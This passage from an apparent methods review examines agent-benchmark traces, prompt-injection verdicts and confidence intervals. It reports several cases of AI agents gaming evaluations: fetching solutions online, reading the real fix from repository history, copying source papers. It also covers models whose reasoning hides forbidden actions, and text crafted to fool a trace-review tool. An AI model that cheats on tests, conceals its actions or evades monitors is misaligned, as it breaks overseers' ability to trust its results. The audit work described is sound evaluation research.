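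That correction may be too large. Of the 364 passing traces, 110 mentioned the file or its guidelines, but in many of them the file seems to have supplied only ordinary advice, such as how to install software. Stein and colleagues confirmed cheating in nine traces. Counting only those nine as failures gives 355 of 445, or 79.8%, still above the other six entries they audited. The correction should therefore be between 2 and 10 points, depending on how much the file helped in the other runs.

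Terminal-Bench's maintainers gave a somewhat different account. They wrote that ForgeCode's agent builds the file itself and had several times fetched the solution from the internet. They set those runs' scores to zero. Stein and colleagues found one attempt to cheat in about 900 passing traces from the six other entries, and it failed.

Public traces also helped people judge how much a flaw in SWE-bench mattered. In this benchmark, an agent gets a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed and has to fix the bug. In 2025 users noticed that the copies' version history still contained later changes, including the real fix, and that some agents had looked at them. The SWE-bench project stores the logs of leaderboard entries, so, as CAISI notes, the public could assess the flaw's effect on earlier results. The maintainers corrected the copies and said, based on a quick, preliminary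 search, that the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs.

Traces can show that an agent read the fix, but measuring how much that changed its score requires a rerun. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports such a rerun for SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark whose public version had the same flaw. Removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 points.

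Counting the traces in which an agent opened the fix would have given different corrections from measuring its score without the fix. Opus 4.6 opened the fix in 4.7% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.9 points without it. GPT-5.4 opened it in 5.3% of tasks, and its score fell by 3.3 points. The two measures can differ because an agent may solve some of those tasks anyway or learn about the fix in another way, and because scores vary by chance between runs.

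In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) found the same flaw in their own runs of SWE-bench Verified, where agents copied the human fix from the repository history.

All these cases concern false successes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for false failures instead. They took 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In these runs, agents had operated websites, business software or a desktop computer. Two language models independently judged every run. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

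Of the 150 failures, 23 were wrongly marked as failures (15.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, for example because a correct answer didn't match the expected text. In the other seven, the task was broken, such as when a website required visitors to prove they were human. Five more runs were too unclear to judge.

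If the same error rate applied to an agent that scored 40%, the 16 rejected solutions alone would imply a true success rate of about 46%. The error rate varied between benchmarks. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, and five in 23 runs on WebArena. Those samples are small, and the Wilson intervals for the two error rates overlap (0% to 14% and 10% to 42%).

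The interval around the 15.3% accounts for which runs were sampled but not for who reviewed them. On the 104 runs that every reviewer judged, one of the language models called 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups called 20.2% wrong. That 12.5-point gap is slightly wider than the full width of the Wilson interval, although Dong and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest runs for this comparison. They also didn't sample any successes, so their audit can't show whether false successes would offset the false failures in an agent's score.

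Outsiders can also apply a stricter standard than the benchmark's own. METR paid maintainers of open-source projects to review SWE-bench Verified patches from runs published by the research group Epoch AI. METR reported that many passing patches wouldn't be merged into the real project. These patches were scored correctly, but they are weaker evidence of skill than the score suggests.

OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its audit focused on 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

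### Checks on prompt injection verdicts

Outsiders have checked attack verdicts much less. The people who ran the attacks did most of the checking, and they usually read only a sample of the traces.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that load add-on instructions, compares the verdicts of two language-model judges with the traces. The researchers took equal numbers of recorded successes and failures and checked the traces for evidence that the attack had taken effect. The verdicts matched the researchers' findings in 94% of one judge's sample and 98% of the other's. In every mismatch, the judge had recorded a success that hadn't happened.

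Half of each sample was successes, so these figures mean that about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were false. At the higher rate, one or two of the 12 successful attacks on system B in the invented benchmark would be false. The researchers overturned no recorded failures, but they note that this doesn't prove the judges never miss a success.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) re-examines a different label, whether the agent hid the attack from the user, in 500 successful injections. The original judge, GPT-4o, counted 198 hidden attacks, a second model counted 214, and two people counted 201. These totals are close, but errors in individual labels could cancel out, and the check did not cover whether the attacks had succeeded.

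A model reviewer can also be wrong. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a collection of agent runs, some of them hijacked by planted instructions, with a label on every step. A language model objected to many of the labels on runs that look like attacks but aren't. A person then read 1,200 runs in full, found 99.6% of the labels correct, and traced those objections to mistakes by the model. The same kind of reading had earlier revealed that fewer than one in ten of the labels on attacked runs were correct in a first draft of the collection.

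Outsiders use AgentDojo's public logs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses 947 AgentDojo cases, each with a recorded run in which the planted text reached the agent, to build 2,828 new traces for testing monitoring software. It doesn't re-check the logs' verdicts.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a flaw in some AgentDojo cases. The planted text overwrites information the user's task requires, such as the details of a bill to pay, so the agent can't complete the task even if it resists the attack. The flaw lowers the score for usefulness under attack but doesn't directly change the attack success rate.

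None of these works checks attack verdicts that someone else published. Erez and colleagues came closest by relabelling Garak's verdicts, but they generated the responses themselves. The existing audits can't show whether errors in prompt injection results are as large as those in hacking and coding benchmarks or much smaller.

### Corrections and sampling error

The corrections are easier to judge when compared with the sampling error of the same results. The margins of error below apply to claims about new tasks of the same kind and assume the tasks are independent. The first two also assume a success rate near 50%.

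| Audit | Size of the correction | 95% sampling margin |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | 0.3 points | ±15 points (40 tasks) |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | 4.8 points | ±23 points (15 tasks) |
| Stein and colleagues, top Terminal-Bench entry | 2 to 10 points | ±4 to ±8 points (445 runs on 89 tasks) |
| Dong and colleagues, an agent that scored 40% | About 6 points | ±9 points (100 tasks) |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | From 11.3 to over 270 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

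For Terminal-Bench, the smaller margin is calculated as if all 445 runs were independent, and the larger one as if the five runs of each task always agreed.

On small benchmarks, sampling error is usually a bigger problem than the flaws found by reading traces. Forty Cybench tasks give such a rough estimate that removing 0.3% of the runs makes no practical difference. But if CVE-Bench had 1,000 tasks and the same share of loopholes, the margin of error would shrink to about 3 points, which is smaller than the 4.8-point correction.

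Corrections also tend to affect some systems more than others, so they can change a ranking even when they are small on average. Of the seven Terminal-Bench entries in the audit, only the one in first place had gained from cheating.

Wrong verdicts matter even more when attack success rates are low. If a benchmark records one successful attack in 100 cases against a defence, correcting a single false success would lower the rate from 1% to zero, and finding one missed success would double it. Checking the recorded success requires reading only one trace, but finding missed ones means reading the other 99.

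### What reviewers miss

All the counts of successful cheating are lower bounds, because people confirmed the cases that a tool had flagged but didn't read all the remaining traces for cases it had missed. CAISI warns of this. AISI also describes its attempt rates as lower bounds, but that holds only if its monitor raises few false alarms, which AISI worked to reduce but didn't rule out. The error rate that Dong and colleagues report could be too high or too low, since their reviewers judged every run in the sample rather than only flagged ones.

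Mohl and colleagues measured how much automated reviewers miss. They had two language models scan traces for four kinds of benchmark flaw and compared the results with human labels. For traces where the agent could access the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 70% and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Sonnet caught only 17% of the traces with broken tools.

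Even these figures may overstate how well the scanners perform. The people who labelled the test traces could see what the scanners had flagged, which may have biased their labels towards the scanners' answers. Mohl and colleagues also acknowledge that people overlook flaws in long traces. On the other hand, some flaws the scanners found would have been hard or impossible for people to spot unaided.

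People need to check the scanners' flags because some are false alarms. If 5% of traces had the flaw, about four in five of GPT-5.4's flags would be wrong. Reviewers without enough background do especially badly on security benchmarks. The scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench trace, probably because hacking tasks involve looking for information that the agent isn't supposed to have.

A review that finds no flawed traces also needs an upper bound on their rate. This is the upper bound for zero successes divided by the share of flawed traces that the reviewer catches. Mohl and colleagues calculate that to show a rate below 5%, a person who catches 80% of flaws would have to find none in about 75 traces, and a scanner that catches half would have to find none in about 120. The same scanner would have to find none in about 2,000 traces to rule out a rate of 0.3%, which is CAISI's figure for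 Cybench.

Reviewers have to look at a model's actions, because neither its answers about what it did nor its written reasoning is a reliable record of them. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of cases.

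A trace may also lack the evidence a reviewer needs. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two language models recognised 8 correct solutions as wrongly rejected, down from 14, and the other recognised 6, down from 10. A fault in the scoring program may not appear in the trace at all.

An adversary could also write text that hides a problem from the reviewer. Stein and colleagues tested this on their own tool in a different task, where it had to find groups of harmless-looking requests that together form a cyberattack. Adding text designed to scatter related traces across unrelated groups lowered the tool's average precision, where 1 is perfect, from an already low 0.10 to 0.01.

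Some verdicts remain uncertain even with all the evidence, because reviewers disagree about what the rules allow. In one CVE-Bench run, an agent used a secret key it appeared to remember from training. Mohl and colleagues' two scanners both detected this, but neither the scans nor the human grader's review settled whether it was a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge.

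## How to publish traces, and the reasons for holding some back

A published trace is useful if a stranger can work out the verdict from it without trusting the publisher. Checking the original verdict requires a record of that run, because a second run may end differently. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, ran 432 maths questions twice on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, under identical conditions and at temperature zero. On 34 questions, one run got the answer right and the other got it wrong.

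### What a trace must contain

| Field | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Case, scenario and attempt identifiers | Which cases form a cluster, how many attempts each case had, and how two systems did on the same case |
| Exact inputs, including the system prompt and the planted text | Whether the case tests what its label describes, and whether both systems faced the same attack |
| Model version, provider, date and settings | Whether both systems ran under the same conditions |
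| Every tool call and its result, in order | Whether the agent saw the planted text, and what it did next |
| Final state of the environment, or the submitted files | Whether the harm happened |
| Scorer code and its raw output | Whether the code gives the recorded verdict, and what a different rule would give |
| Errors, timeouts and retries | Which runs belong in the denominator |

When a trace records a successful attack on a banking agent, the reader can find the planted text in a tool result, the transfer in a later tool call, and the payment in the final list of transactions. Running the scorer's code on that list should reproduce the recorded verdict. Without the final state, readers may miss a scoring fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, in which the scorer gave full marks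 to an empty submission.

Case identifiers have to stay the same from run to run. If a benchmark's designers don't supply them, AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, numbers the cases automatically, and those numbers won't match across runs if someone shuffles the list. Case 17 for system A could then be a different attack from case 17 for system B, which would invalidate a paired comparison. Scenario identifiers are just as important, because readers need them to compute clustered standard errors.

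A model's name isn't enough to identify it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found that some providers replace the model without notice while keeping its name, and that a reseller may serve copies with different numerical precision. Tool settings matter too. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI was running it with access.

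Tool results can reveal problems that the testers didn't know to look for. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. People noticed only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which showed the model that it was in a test.

Failed runs belong in the release because counting them can change a rate substantially. In a chemistry test by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% when server failures counted as wrong answers and 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. Dubois and colleagues drop incomplete runs before their worked analysis, which suits their purpose, but readers of a published release need those runs to check the total number behind a rate.

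### Labels with their evidence attached

A complete trace can run to hundreds of pages, so a reader also needs to know which parts support the verdict. Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, a tool that checks finished runs for scores an agent obtained through a shortcut instead of the skill under test. It records which parts of the trace support its verdict.

HackDetect keeps a folder for each run with the task's rules, the messages and tool calls, the submitted files and the scorer's output. Each submitted file has a hash, a fingerprint of its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A program first picks out suspicious passages without labelling them. A language model then takes one passage at a time and decides whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. It must cite the exact events, files and lines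 behind its answers, and HackDetect rejects any citation to anything not in the folder. The folder also keeps the model's instructions and settings and a list of what it read, so another person can repeat the audit.

Requiring all three answers prevents some false accusations. For example, HackDetect doesn't count an agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, because that agent has not inflated its score.

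Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, 331 of 494 passing runs (67%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, which tests research and engineering tasks, 24 of 36 did. No other group of traces exceeded 22%, and five groups had none. When people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science traces by hand, 29 of HackDetect's 31 detections were correct, but it had missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions, so the 67% is more likely to be too low than too high.

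Adeniji and colleagues proposed a similar rule for all automated labels in October 2026. Each label should come with the evidence for it, a statement of whether the question applied to that run, and a note if something cut the run short. Any human correction should appear alongside the original label.

Their experiment shows why a label without its trace can mislead. They gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. In one run it returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The detectors correctly recorded that the wrong value had not spread and that the model had not rechecked it. A reader who saw only the second label might conclude that the model had trusted the calculator.

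Saved traces also let people fix a detector without paying for new runs. Adeniji and colleagues applied a revised version of one detector to the same traces after a review exposed gaps in the original. For one model, the number of undecided events fell from 56 of 155 to 6.

For a failed prompt injection, the same rule would require a pointer to the agent's relevant actions, a note on whether the agent ever saw the planted text, and, if the run hit a time limit, a note saying so.

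### Inspect logs and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Evaluators can use an existing format to publish traces. Inspect's documentation page *Log Files* describes logs that hold each case's input, output, target answer and score, along with the tool calls, settings and errors. A command extracts the configuration from a log so that someone else can run the same test. If a reviewer changes a score, the log keeps the old value and adds the reviewer's name and reason.

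Some of Inspect's defaults need attention before publication. Unless the tester asks for all raw requests and responses, Inspect saves only those from the first few calls to each model and from any calls that failed. When someone retries a failed evaluation, Inspect writes a second log and leaves the first in place, so releasing only the second hides the earlier errors.

Readers also need to be careful when rescoring a log, because this runs scorer code, and importing a Python file runs whatever code is in it. Inspect's scoring command used to import a scorer file just because a log named it, which could have let a stranger's log run a program on the reader's computer. Inspect has changed the command so that it no longer does this.

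For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and nine models, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the traces. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website now lists 26,597 runs, although the team has paused adding new models. The traces are encrypted to stop automated scrapers from collecting the benchmark's contents, but visitors can download them and decrypt them with a script from the same page.

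The logs have already led to corrections in the leaderboard's own results. They showed that one customer-service agent had real test examples in its instructions, so Kapoor and colleagues removed its scores. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% when graded automatically and 95.5% when graded manually. But none of the nine benchmarks is about cybersecurity, so the release offers little guidance on how to handle working attacks.

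### Reasons for holding traces back

Attack text is the hardest part of a security trace to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), warns that publishing jailbreak tests in full would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the tested models. Attacks can also transfer to other models, as one participant's template did in the Gray Swan competition.

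The objection is weak for attacks that are already public, such as AgentDojo's standard one. For new attacks, the publisher can replace the planted text with a placeholder and leave the agent's actions and the final state visible. Readers can still confirm that the money moved. The publisher has to remove the text everywhere it appears, since agents often quote what they read. ISED suggests sending the full methods to the model's developer and to trusted public bodies. The publisher could release them to everyone once the developer has fixed the weakness.

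Publication can also spoil a benchmark for later use. If the attacks end up in training data, a model may learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others, and its ASR will be misleadingly low. Leaks can also affect a running test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where agents came across a benchmark's answers online. Encryption helps against scrapers, but an agent with internet access and a command line could run a public decryption script. ISED recommends keeping some cases private. It adds that the private share may have to be large, because developers can generate similar training examples from the cases they have seen, and evaluators still disagree about how much is enough. CAISI suggests that designers could share solution files only on request.

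Private data is easier to deal with, because many security benchmarks use invented people and accounts. Their traces contain little to protect apart from passwords to the testers' own systems and the names of reviewers. Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out personal information when preparing logs. If the testers used real data, they should give each name or account number its own substitute and use it throughout, so that readers can still see, for example, that a payment went to the attacker's account and not the landlord's.

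A company may want to keep its system prompt or the design of its safeguards secret. It can publish a hash of the prompt, which lets a reader confirm that every run used the same one. The reader still can't judge whether the prompt was fair, for example whether it warned the agent about the exact attacks being tested. An outside reviewer who has agreed to keep the prompt confidential can check that.

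Some providers don't return a model's raw reasoning, so evaluators can't publish it. Readers can usually still check whether an attack succeeded, because that depends on the agent's actions and their effects, but the missing reasoning limits claims about why the agent acted. Adeniji and colleagues counted how often models corrected a wrong value without mentioning it. They treat those counts as upper bounds for models with hidden reasoning, which may have noted the error there. Publishers should mark the reasoning as unavailable so that readers don't assume the model wrote none.

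File size is a weak reason to hold back traces at the scale of most security benchmarks. The leaderboard's first 21,730 runs contain about 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 115,000 per run. At four characters per token, 100 such runs would take about 46 megabytes as plain text. Screenshots and long runs take more space, and Inspect logs can reach several gigabytes. But the newer Inspect format stores repeated messages once and compresses better, making typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

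### What a partial release still lets people verify

CAISI advises evaluators to share their transcripts. If they need to keep part of the test private, they can share transcripts for a representative subset of the tasks. If they can't share any, they can still publish the configuration of the runs and the method they used to review the transcripts for cheating and other problems. This helps readers judge how careful the evaluators were, but doesn't let them check the verdicts themselves.

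Other ways of limiting access fall between full publication and none:

| Method | What a reader can verify | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a public script | Everything in the trace | Nothing extra, but attackers can decrypt it too |
| Access on request | Everything, if the publisher approves the reader | For everyone else, the findings of approved readers |
| Redaction | The number of runs, the agent's actions and the final state, if those fields remain | Anything that depends on the missing text, such as whether the attack was realistic |
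| Published hashes | That a trace released later is unchanged since the hash appeared | Every verdict, until the release |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer's stated method and findings | The reviewer's care and independence |

Encryption suits benchmarks whose main risk is contamination, but is a poor choice for attacks that still work. Access on request is better for those attacks, as long as the publisher doesn't turn away likely critics. A hash reveals nothing about a long trace, but someone could guess a short text and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a secret random string to the text before hashing prevents this.

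An outside body can also hold the test itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. This prevents developers from tuning their models to the data, although the public can't inspect it.

A sensible approach for a security benchmark with new attacks is to publish all the verdicts, a hash of every trace and redacted traces, and to have an outside reviewer read a sample of the originals.

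### What a random sample proves

The value of a sample depends on how it was chosen. If a publisher picks 30 of system B's 100 traces to show, and all 30 verdicts are correct, the other 70 could still all be wrong. Selection can also make a benchmark look worse than it is. Five of the groups in the HackDetect study contained only traces already marked as suspicious. One of these groups, from SWE-bench Verified, had misleading scores in 23 of 106 traces (22%), while the government audit described earlier, which covered complete logs, found shortcuts in about 0.3% of runs on the same benchmark.

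Picking traces deliberately is still a good way to find faults, and Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that stopped near a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. But only a random sample supports a claim about the unread traces.

Suppose a reviewer draws 30 of the 100 traces at random, reads them and finds no wrong verdicts. Let $D$ be the number of wrong verdicts among all 100. The first wrong one has a 70 in 100 chance of being among the unread traces. If it is, the second has a 69 in 99 chance, and so on:

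$$P(\text{no wrong verdict in the sample})=\frac{\binom{100-D}{30}}{\binom{100}{30}}=\frac{70}{100}\times\frac{69}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{71-D}{101-D}.$$

| Wrong verdicts among the 100 | Chance that the 30 include none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 3.4% |

A clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time if nine of the 100 verdicts were wrong, and slightly more than 5% of the time if eight were. The reviewer can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most eight are wrong.

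The earlier formula gives a bound of 9.5% for zero events in 30 independent cases. That bound applies to an unlimited population, such as all the further runs the same judge might score. The bound of 8 wrong verdicts applies only to these 100 traces, where the reviewer already knows that 30 verdicts are correct. If the reviewer read all 100 and found no errors, the benchmark would have no wrong verdicts, but the upper bound on the judge's error rate for new runs would still be 2.95%. The two kinds of bound are closer when the sample is a small part of the whole. If the reviewer found no errors in 30 traces out of 1,000, the bound would be 93 wrong verdicts, or 9.3%.

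The bound of 8 relies on the random draw, so it holds even when cases share scenarios, however the wrong verdicts are grouped. The 9.5% bound does require independent cases.

SciPy gives the bound for any sample:

```python
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

def most_wrong(total, read, found=0):
    return max(d for d in range(total + 1)
               if hypergeom.cdf(found, total, d, read) > 0.05)

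print(most_wrong(100, 30))           # 8
print(most_wrong(100, 30, found=1))  # 13
```

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong verdict. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 8 to 10.

Eight possible errors is a lot for a system with 12 recorded successes. A better plan for system B is to read all 12 successes and a random 30 of the 88 failures. If all 42 verdicts are correct, at most 6 of the failures are really successes, so attacks succeeded on between 12 and 18 of the 100 cases. A reviewer would have to read 78 of the 100 traces to show that at most one verdict is wrong, and 95 to show that none is.

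### Who should draw the sample, and when

The publisher shouldn't draw the sample in private, because it could discard samples without anyone knowing. If 8 of 100 verdicts are wrong, a single random sample of 30 has a 5% chance of including none of the wrong ones. A publisher who draws 20 samples has about a 65% chance of getting at least one with no wrong verdicts. Publishing the random seed doesn't solve this if the publisher chose the seed, since the publisher could have tried many seeds.

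The draw should also come after the verdicts are final. Otherwise the publisher could correct only the 30 verdicts that people will check. The publisher should first post a list of every run, including failed ones, with its verdict and a hash of its trace. An outsider then draws the sample. If no outsider is available, the publisher can announce a rule that uses a future public random number, such as a lottery result, to select the traces. Anyone who receives the traces can recompute the hashes to confirm that the traces haven't changed.

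A publisher that refuses to release a chosen trace shouldn't be allowed to substitute another. The safe rule is to count the missing trace as a wrong verdict. If two of the 30 traces are missing and the other 28 are correct, the bound rises from 8 to 17.

Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the official one, as Dubois and colleagues recommend for any human check of automated labels. In Adeniji and colleagues' study, a team member reviewed traces with the automatic labels on screen and agreed with 83% of the labels for whether a model had rechecked its work. Two people who couldn't see the labels agreed with 78% and 68%. The two groups read different traces, so hiding the labels may not explain the whole gap. However, the first reviewer accepted all the labels in one step for 67 of 90 traces, which makes it too easy to agree.

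*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) also recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guidance covers capability tests, not attacks on safeguards, but the reasoning applies to both.

Publishing samples gradually exposes the cases in a private benchmark. If each new system gets a fresh random sample of 30 cases from the same 100, about 66 will be public after three systems. Reusing the same 30 would protect the other 70, but developers would know in advance which cases people will check. A benchmark that has to stay private for years therefore needs an outside reviewer who draws a new sample for each system, reads it in confidence and publishes the number of traces read and the number of wrong verdicts found.

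## Presenting the rate, the interval and the traces together

A reader can judge an attack success rate only if its interval and traces come with it. Most benchmark papers publish the rate alone.

### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure includes papers that gave only an error estimate, though people often quote it as the share that ran a test.

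The figure is approximate and a little old. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and for most of them a single expert answered the review's questions. On the 46 papers that two experts read, average agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the habit persists. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that published success rates without formal intervals or significance tests, and attributes this partly to the cost of running agents. Canadian and US government institutes now ask for confidence intervals in their guidelines, as Arawjo notes, but often don't recommend a method.

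Scores are also hard to interpret when a report leaves out details of the test. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which one to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark version, the agent software, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older papers on coding, maths and general knowledge averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models.

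This was a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, so the averages describe only these twelve papers. They also measure disclosure, not quality. None of the five items is a confidence interval, so a paper could get the maximum score of 1 without reporting one.

### Meta-SecAlign, PACE and MemForm

Three recent security papers print bare percentages in their main results tables. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore planted instructions. Li and colleagues built PACE, a defence that checks each tool call before it runs. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on the way agents form long-term memories.

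| | Chen and colleagues (Meta-SecAlign) | Li and colleagues (PACE) | Pan and colleagues (MemForm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Clopper-Pearson, in an appendix | Wilson, for one result | Bootstrap, in an appendix |
| Related cases | Treated as independent | Plan to resample whole tasks, but no such intervals in the main tables | Resample whole cases, each with all its queries |
| Judge | A fixed rule or a named model for each benchmark | Official scorers and a model judge, with no agreement figure | A model judge that agreed with two other models on 95% and 93% of responses |

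Chen and colleagues estimate each count by multiplying the rounded percentage by the number of cases and rounding to a whole number, then compute the interval from that count. This works for their AgentDojo result, because 18 is the only count out of 949 that rounds to 1.9%, but it works badly for a benchmark of 31,134 cases, where any count from 47 to 77 rounds to the printed 0.2%. They use 62, which gives an interval of 0.15% to 0.26%. A count of 47 would give 0.11% to 0.20%, and 77 would give 0.20% to 0.31%. Computing the intervals from the original counts would have avoided the problem.

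The paper reports that the training cut the ASR over cases to 0% on WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, but the attack had succeeded on only 2 of 84 cases before the training. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5, so this result is very weak evidence that the training helped. The 84 cases also share just two user tasks, which the Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't account for.

Printing the counts behind the rates would also have helped Li and colleagues, who record them. For one group of cases, they report an ASR of 0.06% for PACE and 0% for a rival defence. The other rates for that group fit a total of 180 cases, in which one success would be 0.56%. The 0.06% is therefore probably a misprint, and "1 of 180" would have been much harder to get wrong. The way they report their test with an adaptive attacker is a better example. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 cases without a defence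 and on 0 of 30 with PACE, for which the paper gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 11.4%.

Pan and colleagues resample whole cases 10,000 times, so several queries from one case don't count as independent evidence. But their 1,016 cases come from only 235 situations. Each situation probably appears about once in each of the five attack types, so this repetition matters mainly for the average across types.

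Pan and colleagues count attacks only on queries that the model answers correctly both with no memory and with clean memory, so each model has its own set of queries as the denominator. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more vulnerable than Qwen3.8-Flash. If the denominator also includes the queries that a model got wrong without any attack, the order reverses. They publish both versions and warn against reading the first as a safety ranking.

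One result in *Meta-SecAlign* shows what traces add to a confidence interval. After security training, the model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks (interval 76% to 91%), up from 59.8% (49% to 70%). These intervals make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show why a security measure made the agent more useful. Chen and colleagues read the logs and found that the original model often produced no usable tool call or got stuck in a loop. They couldn't establish the cause, but both models' logs are in AgentDojo's public repository, where others can examine them.

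### Counts, methods and rounding

A published rate should come with its count and denominator, because the same percentage can rest on different amounts of evidence. A rate of 12% could be 3 of 25 cases (95% Wilson interval 4% to 30%), 12 of 100 (7% to 20%) or 120 of 1,000 (10% to 14%).

Printing the count also makes it safe to round the percentage, because readers can still recompute the interval from the exact result. In a benchmark of 100 cases, each case changes the rate by one percentage point, so "12.00%" suggests a precision that the test doesn't have. Whole percentages are enough for a few hundred cases unless the rate is very low.

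A paper should report each interval with its method, its confidence level and the unit it resampled. *FlyAOC*, which tests agents on organising research about fruit-fly genes, resamples genes and warns that its intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of genes, not how much a second run would differ. A label such as "95% bootstrap interval, 10,000 resamples of whole scenarios" shows which kind of variation the interval covers.

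Readers also need to know the number of attempts per case and the judge, because either can change the rate without any change in the system. In one test, *Meta-SecAlign* counts a case as a success if any of six versions of the attack works, but its AgentDojo test uses only one version. It reports both rates as "ASR", so a reader who missed the definitions could compare them directly.

### Error bars

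An error bar can show one standard error on each side of the rate or a 95% interval, and the two look the same on a chart. For system B, one standard error each way runs from 8.8% to 15.2%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a one-standard-error bar has only about a 68% confidence level, although people tend to read it as near certainty.

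Whether error bars show one standard error or a 95% interval matters most when people compare two bars by eye. Suppose two systems have independent results with equal standard errors, and their error bars just touch. If the bars show one standard error, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, which is weak evidence that the systems differ. If they show 95% intervals, it is about 0.006, which is strong evidence. Readers therefore need to know what the bars show to interpret the chart.

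Arawjo finds that AI companies often don't say what their error bars represent. Anthropic labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without specifying a standard error or a confidence level. Sampling within problems also suggests that the bars cover repeat runs of the same problems but not the choice of problems. Scale AI, a data company that runs leaderboards, printed a "±" figure without defining it. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that clearly labelled its bars as 95% intervals.

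Arawjo would replace error bars with bands of colour that are solid across the 95% interval and fade out towards the 99.9% limits. The fading discourages readers from treating the 95% limits as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible rates. The bands suit a chart, but readers can't take exact limits from them, so the numbers should still appear in a table. At low success rates, the table should give both ends of the interval instead of "±", because a Wilson interval extends further above the rate than below it.

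### Categories too small to rank

Suppose a report divides system B's 100 cases into ten categories of ten, such as payments, email and file deletion. The 12 successes could easily be spread across the categories as shown in the table. The last column gives the expected number of categories with each number of successes, if all ten categories have the same true success rate of 12% and the cases are independent.

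| Successes in the category | Printed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Categories in B's results | Categories expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10% | 2% to 40% | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% | 3 | 2.3 |
| 3 or more | 30% | 11% to 60% (for 3) | 1 | 1.1 |

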